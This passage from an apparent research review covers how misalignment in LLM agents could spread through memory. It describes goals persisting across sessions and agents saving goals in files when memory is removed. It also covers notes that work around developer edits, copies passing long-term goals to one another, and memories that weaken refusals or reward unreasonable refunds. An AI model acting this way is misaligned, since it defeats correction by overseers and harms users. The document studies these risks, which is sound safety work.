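*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a goal could pass from one session to another. In the first session, a system prompt gave a model an unwanted goal that it couldn't act on yet. In the second, the same model had an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task, the notes from the first session and a chance to act on the goal. Across ten models, the unwanted action occurred in the second session in 58% of runs when the first prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when it had described only values. It never occurred when both sessions used ordinary prompts.

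Das and colleagues also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. In eight of these ten tests, the memory grew substantially, and in five of the eight, the goal stayed nearly as effective as at the start. The other three involved the most harmful goals. In two, the model recognised the stored goal as suspicious during a session in between and recorded a warning or flagged it. In the third, the goal lost influence as unrelated notes accumulated. A model's ordinary values can therefore lead it to resist an inherited goal, though not reliably.

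Notes written by one model often worked on another. This suggests that an edit could fail without any training. If a developer edits a model's goal but keeps the memory that the unedited version wrote, the notes could bring the old goal back. Clearing the memory might not be enough if the agent can also write files. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, some agents saved the goal in ordinary files, and the unwanted action still occurred in 11% of runs, down from 71% in a matched comparison.

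Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce this behaviour, so their results show that it can happen but not how often. The goals also came from prompts, and goals learned in training might spread differently.

### Pathways to changed values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which an agent's values could change during deployment. The first is unexpected generalisation. Developers choose their training tasks carefully, but an agent that learns during deployment learns from whatever work it receives. In the post's example, training an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use might teach it to deceive more generally. This risk comes mainly from weight updates, though notes about what worked could have a similar but weaker effect.

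The second is reflection that reorganises values. An agent might notice that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sometimes conflict, and rank one above the others. It might also come to see several of its values as special cases of a simpler one, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This doesn't require a weight update, because the agent can save its conclusion as text and read it later.

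One objection is that an agent has good reason to question its methods but little reason to question its goals. The post argues that choosing a method often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and that an agent in the habit of asking this could start to question its larger goals too. It acknowledges that this last step is uncertain and that several other researchers disagree.

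The little experimental evidence suggests that such revisions can happen but are uncommon over short periods. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 25 characters in a desert where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could revise after reflecting on its memories. In three short runs, 8 of 75 characters revised their profiles, and revisions were more common when the software let characters reflect sooner. In separate, longer runs, 27 of the 111 moral rules that characters added were about not deceiving themselves. But the prompt asked characters whether they had changed, which may have encouraged them to report that they had. Ng and colleagues caution that a rewritten profile doesn't show that a model's values or conduct have changed.

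The third pathway is spread through shared memory, in which one copy of a model can pass its conclusions to all the others that read and write the same store. This doesn't need weight updates either, although copies that share weight updates could spread values in the same way. A particular disadvantage of text is that an agent whose personality and lessons are all in files can copy itself without access to the weights. A commenter objected that the post omitted the risk of an agent taking control of its own reward mechanism, and the respondent agreed that it deserved a mention.

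Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises a similar concern. A model could have mostly good motives in testing, then adopt a dangerous long-term goal in some rare situation during real use and pass it to other copies through shared code, memory files or altered prompts. On this argument, long-term goals are especially likely to spread because an agent that has one benefits from getting other agents to work towards it. The model wouldn't need to hide the goal throughout training and testing, since it might not adopt it until later.

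One objection is that each copy of a model sees only its current input. Redwood Research replies that changing the input may be enough, and cites a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Das and colleagues describe a more recent case, from July 2026, in which agents in separate cybersecurity tests at OpenAI left notes in an internal software registry that later agents read and built on. These agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, so the case shows that copies can coordinate through an improvised memory, but not that a long-term goal spread among them.

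A second objection is that models plan too poorly to spread a goal without anyone noticing. Redwood Research largely agreed about the models available when the post appeared and considered the danger quite unlikely then, but expected this protection to disappear soon. Memory can also help keep goals stable. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that agents tend to lose sight of their objective while working on individual steps, and that a stored statement of the objective reduces this drift. A developer could use the same method to support an edited goal, if the agent can't rewrite the statement.

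### Whether selecting memories resembles training

Many memory systems favour records of success. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts a model to draw lessons from several attempts at the same task, and to trust the successful attempts when they conflict with failed ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines agents that save highly rated attempts and retrieve them for similar tasks.

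Memory that carries over between conversations could make the erosion argument apply to a model with frozen weights. Suppose a developer edits a model for brevity, and the model starts to fail at tax questions because it no longer writes out its working. In one session it happens to write out every step and gets the answer right. It saves a note recommending this for tax questions, later answers improve, and the system keeps the note. The edit is still in the weights, but the model now works around it wherever it hinders the task.

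Selection can favour such notes even if they are rare at first. Suppose an agent has 100 notes, and 10 of them help it get around an edit. If each clean-up keeps 90% of those 10 and 60% of the rest, then after five clean-ups about 6 of the 10 and 7 of the other 90 remain. The share of notes that help the agent get around the edit has risen from 10% to 46%, although no one computed a gradient. If the edited behaviour helps with the task, the same process favours notes that support that behaviour.

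Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before those rounds and 54.4% afterwards, with the strategies in its context. This shows that memories of ordinary work can weaken refusal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping successful strategies.

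Their simulation of a customer service agent shows the role of feedback more clearly. Over 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. One memorable success can apparently change an agent's behaviour at once, whereas gradient descent usually needs many small steps.

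Unlike training, selection can only keep or discard existing notes, so a workaround that the agent never tries can't spread. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since it can't reward behaviour that never appears. A prompt can also weaken the effect of selection. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In separate tests where past ratings favoured harmful shortcuts, the same instruction reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

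None of these experiments used a model with an internal goal edit, so the idea that selecting memories can counteract such an edit remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could start an edited and an unedited copy of a model with empty memories and give them the same tasks. After several weeks of use, they could test each copy with its own memory, the other copy's memory and no memory. If the edited copy returned to its old behaviour only with its own memory, that would suggest its saved notes were compensating for the edit.
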